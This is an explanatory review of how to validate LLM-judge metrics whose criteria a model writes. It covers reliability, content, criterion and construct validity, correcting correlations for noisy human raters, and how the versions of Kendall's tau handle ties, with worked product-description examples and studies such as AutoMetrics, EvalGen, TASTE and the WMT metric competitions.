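# Criterion validity and construct validity of automatically generated LLM-judge metrics

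## What generated judge metrics are and what it means to validate one

A generated judge metric scores text using criteria that a language model both writes and applies. Developers use these metrics in place of human raters on tasks with no single right answer, such as writing, dialogue or travel planning. To validate one is to gather evidence that its scores mean what its users take them to mean. Most of the vocabulary for doing so comes from educational and psychological testing, where researchers have debated validity for a century.

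Suppose a team uses a language model to write product descriptions for an online shop. Colleagues have rated 80 of the descriptions thumbs-up or thumbs-down, without giving reasons. The team now wants to try dozens of changes to its prompt, but it can't ask the same colleagues to read several thousand more descriptions. So it gives a model the task instructions and the 80 votes and asks it to propose criteria for a good description. A model then scores every new description against those criteria.

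The example is close to a real one. For *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write search-friendly descriptions of 100 Amazon products. Two of the researchers graded all 100 descriptions and found 51% of them good. The common faults were mentions of bad reviews and excessive length. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used those grades to generate a metric with their system of the same name. Three of the metric's five parts were plain-language criteria: avoiding prohibited content (links, generic phrases, any reference to a product's weaknesses), using an active and positive voice, and placing keywords where search engines will find them. The other two parts were judges that scored the description as a whole, one using graded examples and the other an automatically tuned prompt. Each part carried between 14.9%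 and 26.3% of the weight.

### Judges, rubrics and ratings

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score or compare outputs according to stated criteria. It may score one output at a time, choose between two or rank a list, with or without a reference answer, and it can explain its verdict (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*). The criteria can be minimal. Ryan and colleagues' baseline judge for product descriptions had only the prompt "Is this response good (1) or bad (0)?" A rubric is more detailed and describes what an output must be like to earn each score. Ryan and colleagues' rubric for a chatbot's helpfulness runs from 4, for a response completely aligned with the spirit of the request, down to 0, for one that misses its essence.

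A generated metric is an LLM judge that uses criteria, a rubric or a prompt written by a model, usually from a task description and some human feedback. Researchers compare the metric with human ratings, which are people's scores, votes or accept/reject decisions. A programmer's decision to accept a suggested code edit counts as a human rating, even if she did not intend it as one.

Teams want a substitute for human raters mainly because people are slow and expensive. Prototypes have few users to ask, and an automatic optimizer needs a score for each of the many versions it tries. Reward models, which are networks trained to predict human preferences, are an older alternative, but they typically need thousands of labels. Chehbouni and colleagues accept that LLM judges generally cost less than human labour, but argue that they have been adopted faster than they have been checked. Some unchecked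 use is unavoidable. Shankar and colleagues point out that fully aligning an automatic evaluator would require the user to label every output, which would make the evaluator unnecessary.

### Reliability and three kinds of validity

Reliability is how consistent a measurement is when repeated, whether or not it measures the right thing. If the team scores the same soap description three times with the same judge and gets 4, 2 and 5, the metric is unreliable, and the team can't put much trust in any single score.

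A measurement can be reliable without being valid. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms heavy will give the same person the same wrong weight five times in a row, and averaging the five readings won't remove the error. An LLM judge that adds a point to every description laid out in bullet points has the same defect. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from this distinction. For the same reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which scores each response three times with each of two small judges, reports a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people.

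Many judges are less consistent than the faulty scale. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent of three models on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, gave the same judgement on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Those models are now old, but LLM judges still sample their outputs, so two runs on the same text can differ. Long checklists can make verdicts even less consistent. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, passes a submission only if every relevant rubric item passes, so one item that changes between runs can change the whole verdict. The paper therefore tests grading consistency by grading each of 52 submissions four times, with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as judges.

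Repeating the scoring shows this kind of error directly. Some teams instead use a reliability coefficient from test theory, because they can compute it from a single run without human labels. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows why the result is easy to misread. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists and computed KR-20, a coefficient for how consistently yes/no items rank the answers. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts, 4.72% of which were wrong, and 0.5231 for the error-free verdicts. In simulations at the same error rate, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed from one another. A team whose product descriptions are all about equally good could therefore get a low coefficient even with an excellent judge. Zhu argues that learning about the judge itself requires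 correct labels or several wordings of the judge's instructions.

Content validity is how fully the criteria cover what the score is supposed to measure. For the product descriptions, one would assess it by comparing the generated criteria with the faults people object to. One such fault was excessive length, which none of the three plain-language criteria in the AutoMetrics example covers, though the two whole-description judges might catch it. Ryan and colleagues do not quantify content validity, but they publish the criteria and the judge's written reasoning so that users can assess it themselves. This helps users find missing criteria, but the reasoning is weaker evidence than it seems because a model can give a plausible explanation for a wrong score.

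Criterion validity is how well a metric agrees with an accepted reference standard, here human ratings. The team would check whether descriptions with a thumbs-up tend to score higher than those with a thumbs-down. Researchers usually measure this agreement with a rank correlation such as Kendall's tau, which compares the number of item pairs that the metric and the human ratings put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. Chehbouni and colleagues call the same comparison convergent validity, because they treat human ratings as one more measurement of quality.

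Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the attribute it is named for, such as helpfulness or persuasive tone. This attribute is called the construct. Suppose the "tone and voice" score actually tracks length, and falls as descriptions get longer. It would agree with the votes fairly well because the graders disliked long descriptions, but it would not measure tone. Editing the descriptions would expose the problem. A valid tone score should drop when someone rewrites a lively description in a flat, passive voice at the same length, and hold steady when someone only trims a few words.

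### Validity belongs to a use of the score

Whether a scale is valid depends on what its readings are used for. A scale that reads three kilograms too high can still show which of two people is heavier, or how much weight a dieter has lost over a month, because the error cancels when one reading is subtracted from another. But it would give a nurse the wrong body weight for calculating a drug dose.

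Most measurement theorists take this view of tests in general. The standard reference is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations have published jointly since 1966 (NCME, *Testing Standards*). It defines validity as how far theory and evidence support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular purpose. Shepard (2016) calls this the consensus definition and stresses that it treats interpretation and use as a single idea. However, Bandalos (2018) notes in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences* that no definition is accepted by everyone in the debate, and some critics would separate what a score means from whether to use it.

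A generated metric can therefore be valid for ranking two systems but not for use as a reward to improve one. Suppose the product metric gives too much credit for search keywords. If two description-writing systems use keywords about equally often, the excess credit raises both averages by about the same amount, and the better system still comes out ahead. If one uses far more keywords, even the ranking is in doubt. Now suppose the team uses the score as a reward, repeatedly keeping the highest-scoring prompt and revising it. Adding keywords is an easy way to raise the score, so after enough rounds the descriptions are likely to be stuffed with them. Nobody voted on descriptions like that, so the agreement the team measured on its original 80 descriptions is weak evidence that the metric judges them well.

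Random error also affects the two uses differently. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) scored eight successive versions of each of 39 tables three times. All three scores agreed in 68.6% of cases, which may be consistent enough for comparing averages over many tables. But an optimizer has to pick the best version of each table, and the set of top-scoring versions was the same in all three repetitions for only 41.0% of tables.

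In practice, validation tends to stop earlier than this. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) describe the usual workflow as ending with a correlation between the judge and some reference metric, and object that this captures only one aspect of validity. Users of their documentation scheme for LLM judges, *LLJ Cards*, first write down the application, the audience and the known risks. For example, a metric for summaries that doctors will act on has to meet requirements that don't apply to one for summaries of book reviews.

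### Why generated criteria are a harder case

All of this applies to any automatic metric, but a fixed formula is at least transparent and doesn't change over time. The Flesch–Kincaid grade level, an old readability score, depends only on average sentence length and average syllables per word. Anyone can see what goes into the score, even if they doubt that it measures readability.

The phrase "uses active voice, positive language" has no settled meaning in a generated metric. The model wrote it without a fixed definition, the people who voted never saw it, and the judge has to interpret it afresh for each description. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni et al.) cites work in which LLM judges often used their own interpretation of a criterion instof the definition in the prompt, and confused distinct qualities such as fluency and relevance. Ryan and colleagues also found that metrics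 built with one model performed worse when another model ran them, so the wording alone does not fully define a metric.

People may not know what they mean by a criterion until they have graded some outputs. Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and builds a check for each, on a task of extracting well-known names from tweets. Two of them began by failing any output that contained an entity other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they decided it was enough for *most* entities to be proper nouns. The researchers call this criteria drift. Two others had a rule against hashtags, but one wanted "#Nike" left out and the other wanted it kept as "Nike". EvalGen gave them the same check, which suited only the second. Criteria can also look right to someone and still produce checks that don't match that person's judgements. Eight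 of the nine were pleasantly surprised at how well the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted, but when asked whether the finished checks matched their own grades, the nine gave answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale.

The results on product descriptions show roughly how much human choice of criteria can help. SPADE, a fully automatic predecessor of EvalGen, produced nine checks that caught 49% of the bad descriptions. EvalGen, using criteria that the researchers had chosen, produced four checks that caught 73%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. The researchers who chose the criteria had also graded the descriptions, which probably raised EvalGen's catch rate.

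The other difficulty is that a team may use the same labels to build the metric and to check it. In AutoMetrics, human feedback informs the criteria, supplies the examples in one judge's prompt, guides the tuning of another judge's prompt, and sets the final weights. If the team then reports how well the metric agrees with those same labels, part of the agreement comes from the fitting. For example, AutoMetrics generates 17 candidate judges by default. If 17 pass/fail criteria were independent coin flips, the best of them would match, on average, about 60% of 80 labels split evenly between pass and fail, but only about 50% of new labels.

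The remedy is to build the metric without using all the votes, as Ryan and colleagues do with separate test data, but a team with 80 votes has few to spare. If it holds back 20 and the metric gets 16 of them right, the observed agreement is 80%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 56% to 94%. If the team dislikes the result, rewrites a criterion and tests again on the same 20, it has started fitting the metric to those votes too, and they become a weaker test. That is a good reason to report whether the criteria changed after tuning and what made the team stop, which are two of the questions in the *LLJ Cards* of Chehbouni and colleagues.

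## Criterion validity: human ratings as the reference standard

A criterion validity figure applies only to the outputs and the standard used to measure it. For generated metrics, that standard is nearly always human ratings. Ryan and colleagues report criterion validity as Kendall's tau. The figure depends on the metric, who rated the outputs, which outputs they rated and which statistic the researchers chose. If the shop's team changes any of these, it has to measure validity again.

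The evidence can be concurrent or predictive. Concurrent evidence compares scores with ratings that people give at about the same time, such as the votes on product descriptions. Predictive evidence compares scores with a later outcome, such as each product's sales over the following month. Ryan and colleagues name retention, meaning whether users keep coming back, as one such outcome, but add that these signals are often scarce in prototypes and too slow for optimizing a system. Their five main tests are all concurrent.

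A later outcome isn't necessarily a better standard. In *TastyBench* (2025), Mahajan and colleagues tested whether language models have "research taste", which includes the ability to pick good projects. Their outcome was how quickly a paper gathers citations, and models near the frontier at the time predicted it badly from summaries of the papers. But Mahajan and colleagues suspect that citation rate is a flawed proxy. Citations depend partly on how famous the authors are and how crowded the topic is, so a judge with excellent taste might still predict them poorly. Sales figures have the same weakness, since a discount can sell a badly described product.

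### What different ratings stand for

Ryan and colleagues test their metrics against Likert ratings (scores on a numbered scale), votes and accepted code edits. The best recent example of expert labels is the benchmark in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), where AI safety researchers judged research proposals.

| Rating | Example | What the person expresses | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|---|
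| Likert rating | 20,324 chatbot responses scored 1–5 for helpfulness | The degree of a named quality | How each rater uses the scale |
| Vote | 100 product descriptions marked good or bad | Overall approval, with no reason given | Where each voter draws the line |
| Expert label | Preferences between safety research proposals | A specialist's judgement | Differing assumptions and priorities |
| Accepted code edit | 5,204 suggestions that programmers accepted or rejected | Willingness to use the suggestion at that moment | Haste, and how easy the code is to repair |

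Acceptances, votes and ratings of specific qualities measure different things. A programmer may accept a faulty suggestion because fixing it is quicker than typing the code herself, so a metric that predicts acceptance partly measures convenience. Votes record only approval, so testing whether the product metric's "tone and voice" score measures tone would require at least human ratings of tone.

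### The argument from agreement to quality

Most teams that report a correlation leave the argument behind it unstated. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. The ratings reflect the quality that the team cares about.
2. The metric tracks the ratings on this sample.
3. The sample resembles the outputs that the metric will score in use.
4. So the metric measures that quality in use.

A metric that correlates with human ratings may not correlate with true quality, even when the ratings do, because both correlations are imperfect. If ratings correlate with true quality at 0.7, and the metric correlates with the ratings at 0.7, the correlation between the metric and true quality could be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. It is near the bottom of that range if the metric mostly picks up the part of the ratings that is unrelated to quality, for instance because both the metric and the raters respond to surface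 form. Agreement with the ratings is not enough to determine where in the range a metric falls.

### Whether the ratings reflect quality

Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that human ratings should be treated as a gold standard. They cite Howcroft and colleagues' review of twenty years of human evaluation in text generation, which found that researchers defined the same criteria inconsistently, or not at all, and gave annotators vague instructions.

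Many studies validate judges against SummEval, a set of machine-written news summaries with human scores. Its annotators saw five summaries together and scored fluency from 1 to 5. They were told to consider whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. One later study gave its judge a three-point scale that also covered spelling, punctuation and word choice. Another kept the original definition but labelled the lowest score "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. A third gave its judge no definition. A correlation between any of these judges' scores and the SummEval annotators' scores therefore compares ratings based on somewhat different criteria.

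For much commercial writing, there is arguably no standard above what people think. If shoppers dislike a description, the shop has a reason to change it, whatever a theory of good prose might recommend. This is a fair defence of votes as a measure of approval, but not of accuracy, because a shopper can enjoy a description that gets the fabric wrong. The defence also requires votes from the shoppers who will read the descriptions, whereas two researchers graded the 100 Amazon descriptions.

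Even well-chosen raters may change their criteria partway through grading, as practitioners did in the 2024 EvalGen study. Because grading itself shapes the criteria, nobody can settle them completely in advance, and the reference standard changes while the team is collecting it.

Suppose one of the shop's graders votes on 80 descriptions. She starts by failing any that mention a drawback, but after 40 she decides that a mild drawback is acceptable. If 10 of the first 40 failed only because of the old rule, a metric that applies her final rule perfectly will match 70 of her 80 votes, or 87.5%. Her change of rule caused the other 12.5%, but it would look like error in the metric. Recruiting more graders won't fix this if they all become more lenient in the same way. Regrading the early descriptions once the rule has settled will fix it, and takes far less time than collecting a new set. But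 the criteria can change again whenever a new version of the system produces a fault that no one has seen before.

### Noisy raters and Spearman's formula

Ratings also contain plain noise. A rater misreads a sentence, or gives a 3 on Monday to something she would have given a 4 on Tuesday. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out early in the twentieth century how much such noise lowers a correlation:

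observed r = true r × √(metric reliability × rating reliability)

True r is the correlation the metric and the ratings would have if neither contained random error. Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from real differences between the outputs. The formula follows from treating each score as a true value plus an error. If the errors are unrelated to the true values and to each other, they widen the spread of both sets of scores but don't change how the two sets vary together. A correlation is this shared variation divided by the product of the two spreads, so the errors shrink it.

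If the metric's reliability is 0.9 and the ratings' reliability is 0.5, a metric that tracks the true ratings perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.67 with the observed ratings, which is the square root of 0.9 × 0.5. A team that observes a correlation of 0.47 can divide it by 0.67 to estimate a true correlation of 0.70. Making the metric perfectly consistent would raise this ceiling only to 0.71, but averaging several raters would raise it much more. If each rater has a reliability of 0.5 and their errors are independent, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.75 and the average of five about 0.83. With the same metric, the ceiling rises to 0.82 for three raters and 0.87 for five.

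The formula also shows that a metric can agree with people as well as people agree with each other and still measure something noticeably different from what they rate. Two raters with reliabilities of 0.5 correlate with each other at 0.5, even if they share exactly the same idea of quality. A metric with a reliability of 0.9 reaches the same 0.5 against one of those raters when its true correlation is only 0.75, because its higher reliability makes up for the lower true correlation.

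The formula applies to Pearson's r, the ordinary linear correlation, but not to Kendall's tau. Noise lowers tau too, by an amount that depends on how the scores are distributed. If the two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, a Pearson correlation of 0.67 corresponds to a tau of about 0.47. The formula also assumes that errors are unrelated. If tired raters and the LLM judge both give too much credit to long descriptions, that shared mistake raises the observed correlation, and dividing by the ceiling inflates it further.

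### Disagreement that more raters won't remove

Low agreement among raters can therefore lower a correlation, but it can also make a judge look better than it is. Elangovan and colleagues showed the second effect in *Beyond Correlation* (2025), which Chehbouni and colleagues cite. When many items had divided labels, judges seemed to match the majority label about as well as people matched each other, or better, but they fell well below the human level on items where people agreed. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for items with consistent labels and items with divided ones. The shop would therefore check whether the metric catches the descriptions everyone dislikes before looking at the borderline cases.

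Raters disagree on some items because more than one answer is defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. For example, a description might be playful enough under one reasonable reading of "suits the brand" and too playful under another. Most rating forms still require a single answer, and people and models may choose differently among the defensible ones.

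Requiring raters to choose a single answer can make the worse judge look better. Suppose people rate 100 descriptions, 40 of which could reasonably pass or fail, and they fail all 40. Judge A passes those 40 and is right about the other 60. Judge B fails the 40, as people did, but gets 20 of the clear cases wrong. Judge B agrees with 80% of the ratings and Judge A with only 60%, although all of Judge A's verdicts were defensible. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. In their tests across 11 rating tasks and nine models, judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with these fuller ratings.

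Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) ask in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* whether a judge could replace one of the human annotators. Their test needs at least three people who have rated the same items. It leaves out one annotator at a time and checks on each item whether that person or the judge comes closer to the remaining annotators. The judge counts as beating an annotator if a significance test shows that it does at least as well as that person, minus a margin that the researcher sets in advance. Calderon et al. allow this margin because a judge is cheaper than a person, and they suggest a larger one when the person is an expert. If the judge beats at least half of the annotators, they consider the replacement justified.

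This test doesn't require a single correct answer, and it gives a pass-or-fail decision instead of a correlation that someone has to interpret. Its weakness is that the standard depends on the quality of the annotators. A judge can easily pass against careless raters, and the shop would then know only that the judge is no worse than they were. Only two researchers graded the original product descriptions, which is too few annotators for the test.

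### Experts judging safety research

Getting a usable standard from expert ratings takes a lot of work, as the TASTE study shows. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions about AI safety. They recruited 10 researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field and assigned four to each question. The researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

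Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of a colleague from the other discussion pair 53% of the time, close to chance. Discussion did not improve overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only among judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence, from 59% before discussion to 68% after, and these were a small part of the data. Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident judgements made after discussion, on proposal pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. After limiting how often any proposal could appear, they had 92 pairs. They estimate that an experienced researcher would match the labels on these pairs 77% of the time.

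The best model Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the human ratings on 60% of pairs. Most of the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Reversing the order of the two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. Some models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although the rubric told them not to. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it matched well under half of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

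Noise in the experts' labels explains little of the gap. Suppose that one proposal in every pair is better and that each expert independently picks it with the same probability, p. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². Their 77% agreement therefore implies that p is about 0.87. Even a perfect judge would then match only 87% of the labels. By the same arithmetic, a judge that matches 60% of them picks the better proposal about 64% of the time, still far below the experts' 87%. The sample is small, though, and Baig and colleagues put the uncertainty in the match rate at roughly 10 points either way, so the corrected figure could be anywhere from 50% to 77%.

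That calculation assumes there is a right answer, and the discussions cast some doubt on that. Baig and colleagues analysed transcripts to see why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in another 6% both found it confusing. Discussion or averaging can reduce these errors. But 23% of cases came from different expectations about how well a technique would work, and 21% from giving different weights to qualities such as importance and novelty. Adding raters would make the average of those views more stable, but it wouldn't show that the average is correct.

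A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the humans nor the models had a fair chance to think. The published schedule supports the complaint about the humans, who had 90 minutes of solo reading and 60 of discussion for 15 proposals, or about 10 minutes each. The same reader noted that Fable 5 used few tokens and seemed to have no web search. More thought does seem to help Fable 5, whose accuracy was 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. The models also had no equivalent of the discussion stage.

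Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both performed near chance on TASTE. However, 92 pairs are too few to rank the models with much confidence.

### Whether the sample resembles use

For TASTE, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which one researcher had a strong and clear preference, so the labels are better but the comparisons are easier. Someone who uses a judge to choose between proposals will often face close calls, and for those neither the 60% nor the 77% is a good guide. Removing disputed items before computing a correlation likewise makes the labels cleaner but the sample less like the work the judge will do. The TASTE proposals also all came from one model and one set of prompts.

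The validation task may also differ from the task the judge is used for. Zhu cites work by Landesberg showing that a judge's overall agreement with people can poorly predict how well it picks the best of several candidate responses. The candidates answer the same request and are often close in quality. A typical validation sample instead mixes good and bad answers to many requests, so a judge can do well on it by spotting the very bad ones.

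Teams can answer this objection well by continuing to sample. The shop can have people rate a few dozen randomly chosen current descriptions every month, plus extra ones near the pass mark if its decisions are hardest there. Ratings of old outputs can't cover descriptions that an optimizer hasn't produced yet, so a team that optimizes against the metric has to sample more often. This reduces the savings from using the metric, but it still costs much less than having people rate every description.

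### What test theory adds about the judge

A correlation with ratings does not show why a judge disagrees with people. It may be too strict, or unable to tell good outputs from bad, or easily thrown by the wording of its prompt. Item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a question's difficulty from a student's ability, can help to tell these apart. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied a version of it to seven LLM judges. In their model, the probability that a judge gives an output a score of at least k is

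P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

where θ is the output's underlying quality as estimated from the judge's scores, β_k is the quality at which the judge is as likely as not to give at least k, and α is how sharply the judge discriminates. A strict judge has high thresholds, and an undiscriminating one has a low α. Suppose the threshold for a 4 is 0.5. A judge with an α of 2 gives at least a 4 to an output of quality 1 about 73% of the time, and to an output of quality 0 about 27% of the time. With an α of 0.5 the figures are 56% and 44%, so its scores barely separate the two.

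Choi and colleagues made small changes to each judge's prompt, such as typos, extra line breaks and synonyms, and fitted the model to the scores. Before interpreting a comparison with people, they required the judge to behave consistently across the versions and have a reliability coefficient of at least 0.7. None of the seven judges met both requirements on every criterion. The judges are now old models, but the study also found that consistency depended heavily on the criterion and on how fully the prompt explained it, which matters for any metric whose criteria a model writes.

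The image judges in the study were reliable but lacked criterion validity. Their reliability coefficients ranged from 0.80 to 0.96, higher than those of most text judges. Yet their scores had almost no correlation with human ratings, while text judges reached modest correlations of 0.2 to 0.5. For some image tasks, the estimated quality fell or levelled off as the human score rose. Choi and colleagues suggest that these judges may assess different aspects of quality than people do.

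Choi and colleagues go further and read a coefficient below 0.7 as a sign that a model is fundamentally unfit to judge. Zhu disputes this because the coefficient, like KR-20, also depends on how much the outputs differ in quality. Choi and colleagues' own results give another reason to doubt it. When GPT-4o rated the naturalness of chat responses, its coefficient was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale, so the lower figure can't be due to the model alone.

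Zhu also warns against reading the dependability index, another label-free statistic from classical test theory, as the probability that a pass/fail decision is correct. For the judge that marked science answers, 90% to 96% of decisions were correct at pass marks from four to seven of the ten checklist items, but the index ranged from about 0.52 to 0.74. For error-free marking, it was only 0.54 to 0.68. The index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, so answers that cluster near the pass mark lower it however well the judge scores them.

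### Whether any threshold is good enough

No single correlation threshold for trusting a metric is right for every case. With the reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 used above, a threshold of 0.7 would reject a metric that tracks the true ratings perfectly. The same metric could pass if the team averaged three raters instead of using one. A fixed threshold still has some merit, since it stops a team from finding reasons to accept whatever result it gets.

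The correlation also depends on how widely the outputs vary. Suppose a metric correlates with ratings at 0.8 across all the shop's descriptions, and the team then tests it on a narrower group whose metric scores vary half as much. If the relationship between scores and ratings is otherwise the same, the correlation falls to about 0.55, even though the metric is no worse at judging any particular description. A team could also raise the correlation by adding a few terrible descriptions to the test set.

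A metric can correlate highly with the correct scores and still be too inaccurate for the decision it is used to make. In Zhu's study, the judge's totals correlated with the correct totals at 0.92, which would satisfy almost any threshold. But the judge gave credit for 10.4% of the checklist items that were missing from the answers and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. With a pass mark of six items out of ten, one pass/fail decision in ten was wrong. Ranking the answers would have hidden most of this leniency, because adding about half a point to every total hardly changes the order.

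A team can defend a threshold that it sets in advance for a particular use, based on the consequences of mistakes. For example, if a shop can tolerate publishing at most 5% of its bad descriptions, it should measure the share of bad descriptions that the metric lets through. To be 95% confident of meeting the limit, it would need to test the metric on about 60 descriptions that people have rated as bad, and the metric would have to catch every one.

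## Kendall's tau: how it is computed and what it leaves out

Maurice Kendall introduced his rank correlation, tau, in 1938. It uses only the order of the scores, so a team can compare a metric that runs from 0 to 1 with human ratings from 1 to 5 without converting either scale. But tau has several versions that treat ties differently and can give very different values for the same data.

### Counting pairs

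Kendall's tau compares how the metric and the human ratings order every pair of items. A pair is concordant if the two orders agree, discordant if they are opposite, and tied if the metric, the human ratings or both give the two items equal scores.

Suppose the shop has ratings and metric scores for five product descriptions:

| Description | Human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| Soap | 5 | 0.9 |
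| Lamp | 4 | 0.6 |
| Mug | 4 | 0.7 |
| Rug | 2 | 0.65 |
| Clock | 1 | 0.2 |

Five items make ten pairs. The soap comes first on both measures, so its four pairs are concordant. The clock comes last on both, which adds three more. The mug ranks above the rug on both, for a total of eight concordant pairs. People preferred the lamp to the rug, but the metric scored the rug slightly higher, so that pair is discordant. People gave the lamp and the mug the same rating, so that pair is tied.

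Let C and D be the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, T_h the number that only the people tie, T_m the number that only the metric ties, and n the number of items. The three main coefficients are:

tau-a = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2) = 7 / 10 = 0.70

tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)) = 7 / √(10 × 9) = 0.74

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D) = 7 / 9 = 0.78

Tau-a divides by the total number of pairs, so a single tie keeps it below 1. Tau-b instead divides by the geometric mean of two counts, the number of pairs the metric scores differently (ten here) and the number people rate differently (nine here). Goodman and Kruskal's gamma ignores tied pairs. Tau-c adjusts for scales of different lengths. It equals 2(C − D) / (n²(k − 1)/k), where k is the number of distinct values on whichever measure has fewer, and comes to 0.75 here.

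### Tau as a probability

Without ties, tau has a simple interpretation. If p is the chance that the metric orders a randomly chosen pair as people do, then a share p of the pairs is concordant and a share 1 − p is discordant. Tau is the difference between the two:

tau = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

A tau of 0.3 therefore means that the metric orders 65% of pairs as people do and 35% the other way round. A metric that scored at random would order about 50% of pairs as people do, for a tau of about 0.

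When there are ties, only gamma keeps this interpretation, and only for pairs tied on neither side. The gamma of 0.78 above corresponds to eight correct pairs out of nine. Tau-b has no equally simple interpretation because its denominator combines two different counts of pairs.

Tau gives every pair the same weight. In an otherwise correct ranking of ten descriptions, swapping the best two lowers tau by 0.04, and so does swapping the worst two. A team that publishes only the top description cares much more about the first mistake.

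### Judges that give whole numbers

LLM judges often score in whole numbers, which produces many ties. Suppose the shop cuts its metric's range into five equal steps and reports only the step. The five scores become 5, 4, 4, 4 and 2. The metric now ties the lamp and the mug, as people did, but also ties both with the rug. Seven pairs are concordant and none is discordant. Tau-a stays at 0.70, while tau-b rises from 0.74 to 0.88 and gamma from 0.78 to 1, even though the metric no longer separates the mug from the rug, a pair it ranked correctly before.

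Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, found the same problem on a large scale in machine translation. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has long run a competition to find automatic metrics that match human ratings. In the data that Deutsch and colleagues used, expert translators marked the errors in each translation, and the number and severity of the errors determined its score, so translations without errors got identical scores. For English–German, the human scores were tied for 53% of pairs of translations of the same source text. A judge built on GPT-4 gave tied scores to 70% of the pairs, and Metric-X, a model trained to predict human scores, to 0.7%.

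These metrics scored very differently under different versions of tau. One version, which WMT used in seven of the years from 2010 to 2020, counted every tie in a metric as a mistake unless people had also tied the pair. Under that rule, a judge built on GPT-3.5 scored −0.34. When Deutsch and colleagues broke its ties at random, its score rose to about 0.15, although the random choices added no information about the translations.

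Tau-b, which WMT adopted in 2021, had a different loophole. It is undefined when a metric gives every item the same score, because the denominator is then zero. WMT calculated tau separately for the translations of each source text, then averaged the results, leaving out the undefined ones. A metric could therefore raise its average by giving all the translations of a difficult text the same score. In the 2022 English–German data, MaTESe scored 0.281 to Metric-X's 0.270, but its average covered only 773 source texts, compared with 1,133 for Metric-X. On those 773 texts, Metric-X scored 0.296.

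### Pairwise accuracy and tie calibration

Deutsch and colleagues proposed replacing tau with a form of pairwise accuracy that gives credit for correct ties:

pairwise accuracy = (C + T_hm) / (n(n − 1)/2)

where T_hm is the number of pairs that both the people and the metric tie. For the shop's five descriptions it is 0.80 with the original scores and 0.80 with the whole-number ones. The whole-number scores gain a correct tie between the lamp and the mug, but lose the correct ordering of the mug and the rug.

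The paper gives an example in which the choice of statistic matters more. People score six items 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and another gives them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first metric misorders one of the 15 pairs, while the second separates six pairs that people tied. Tau-b is nearly the same for both, at 0.78 and 0.77. Gamma is higher for the second metric, which gets a perfect score. Pairwise accuracy is 0.93 for the first and 0.60 for the second.

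The second metric deserves the penalty only if a human tie reflects equal quality. Deutsch and colleagues argue that ties between expert error counts usually reflect equal quality, and they trust these ties more than ties in the crowdsourced ratings that WMT used before. A thumbs-up is much cruder than an error count, so two descriptions can both deserve a thumbs-up even when one is clearly better. A metric that scores them differently may be right, but pairwise accuracy would still count the pair as an error.

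The proposal also puts metrics with decimal scores at a disadvantage, since they almost never produce an exact tie. Deutsch and colleagues therefore added a step called tie calibration. It tries many thresholds, treats two scores as tied if they differ by no more than the threshold, and keeps the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. On the shop's data, a threshold of 0.1 would correctly tie the lamp and the mug but wrongly tie the mug and the rug, so accuracy would stay at 0.80.

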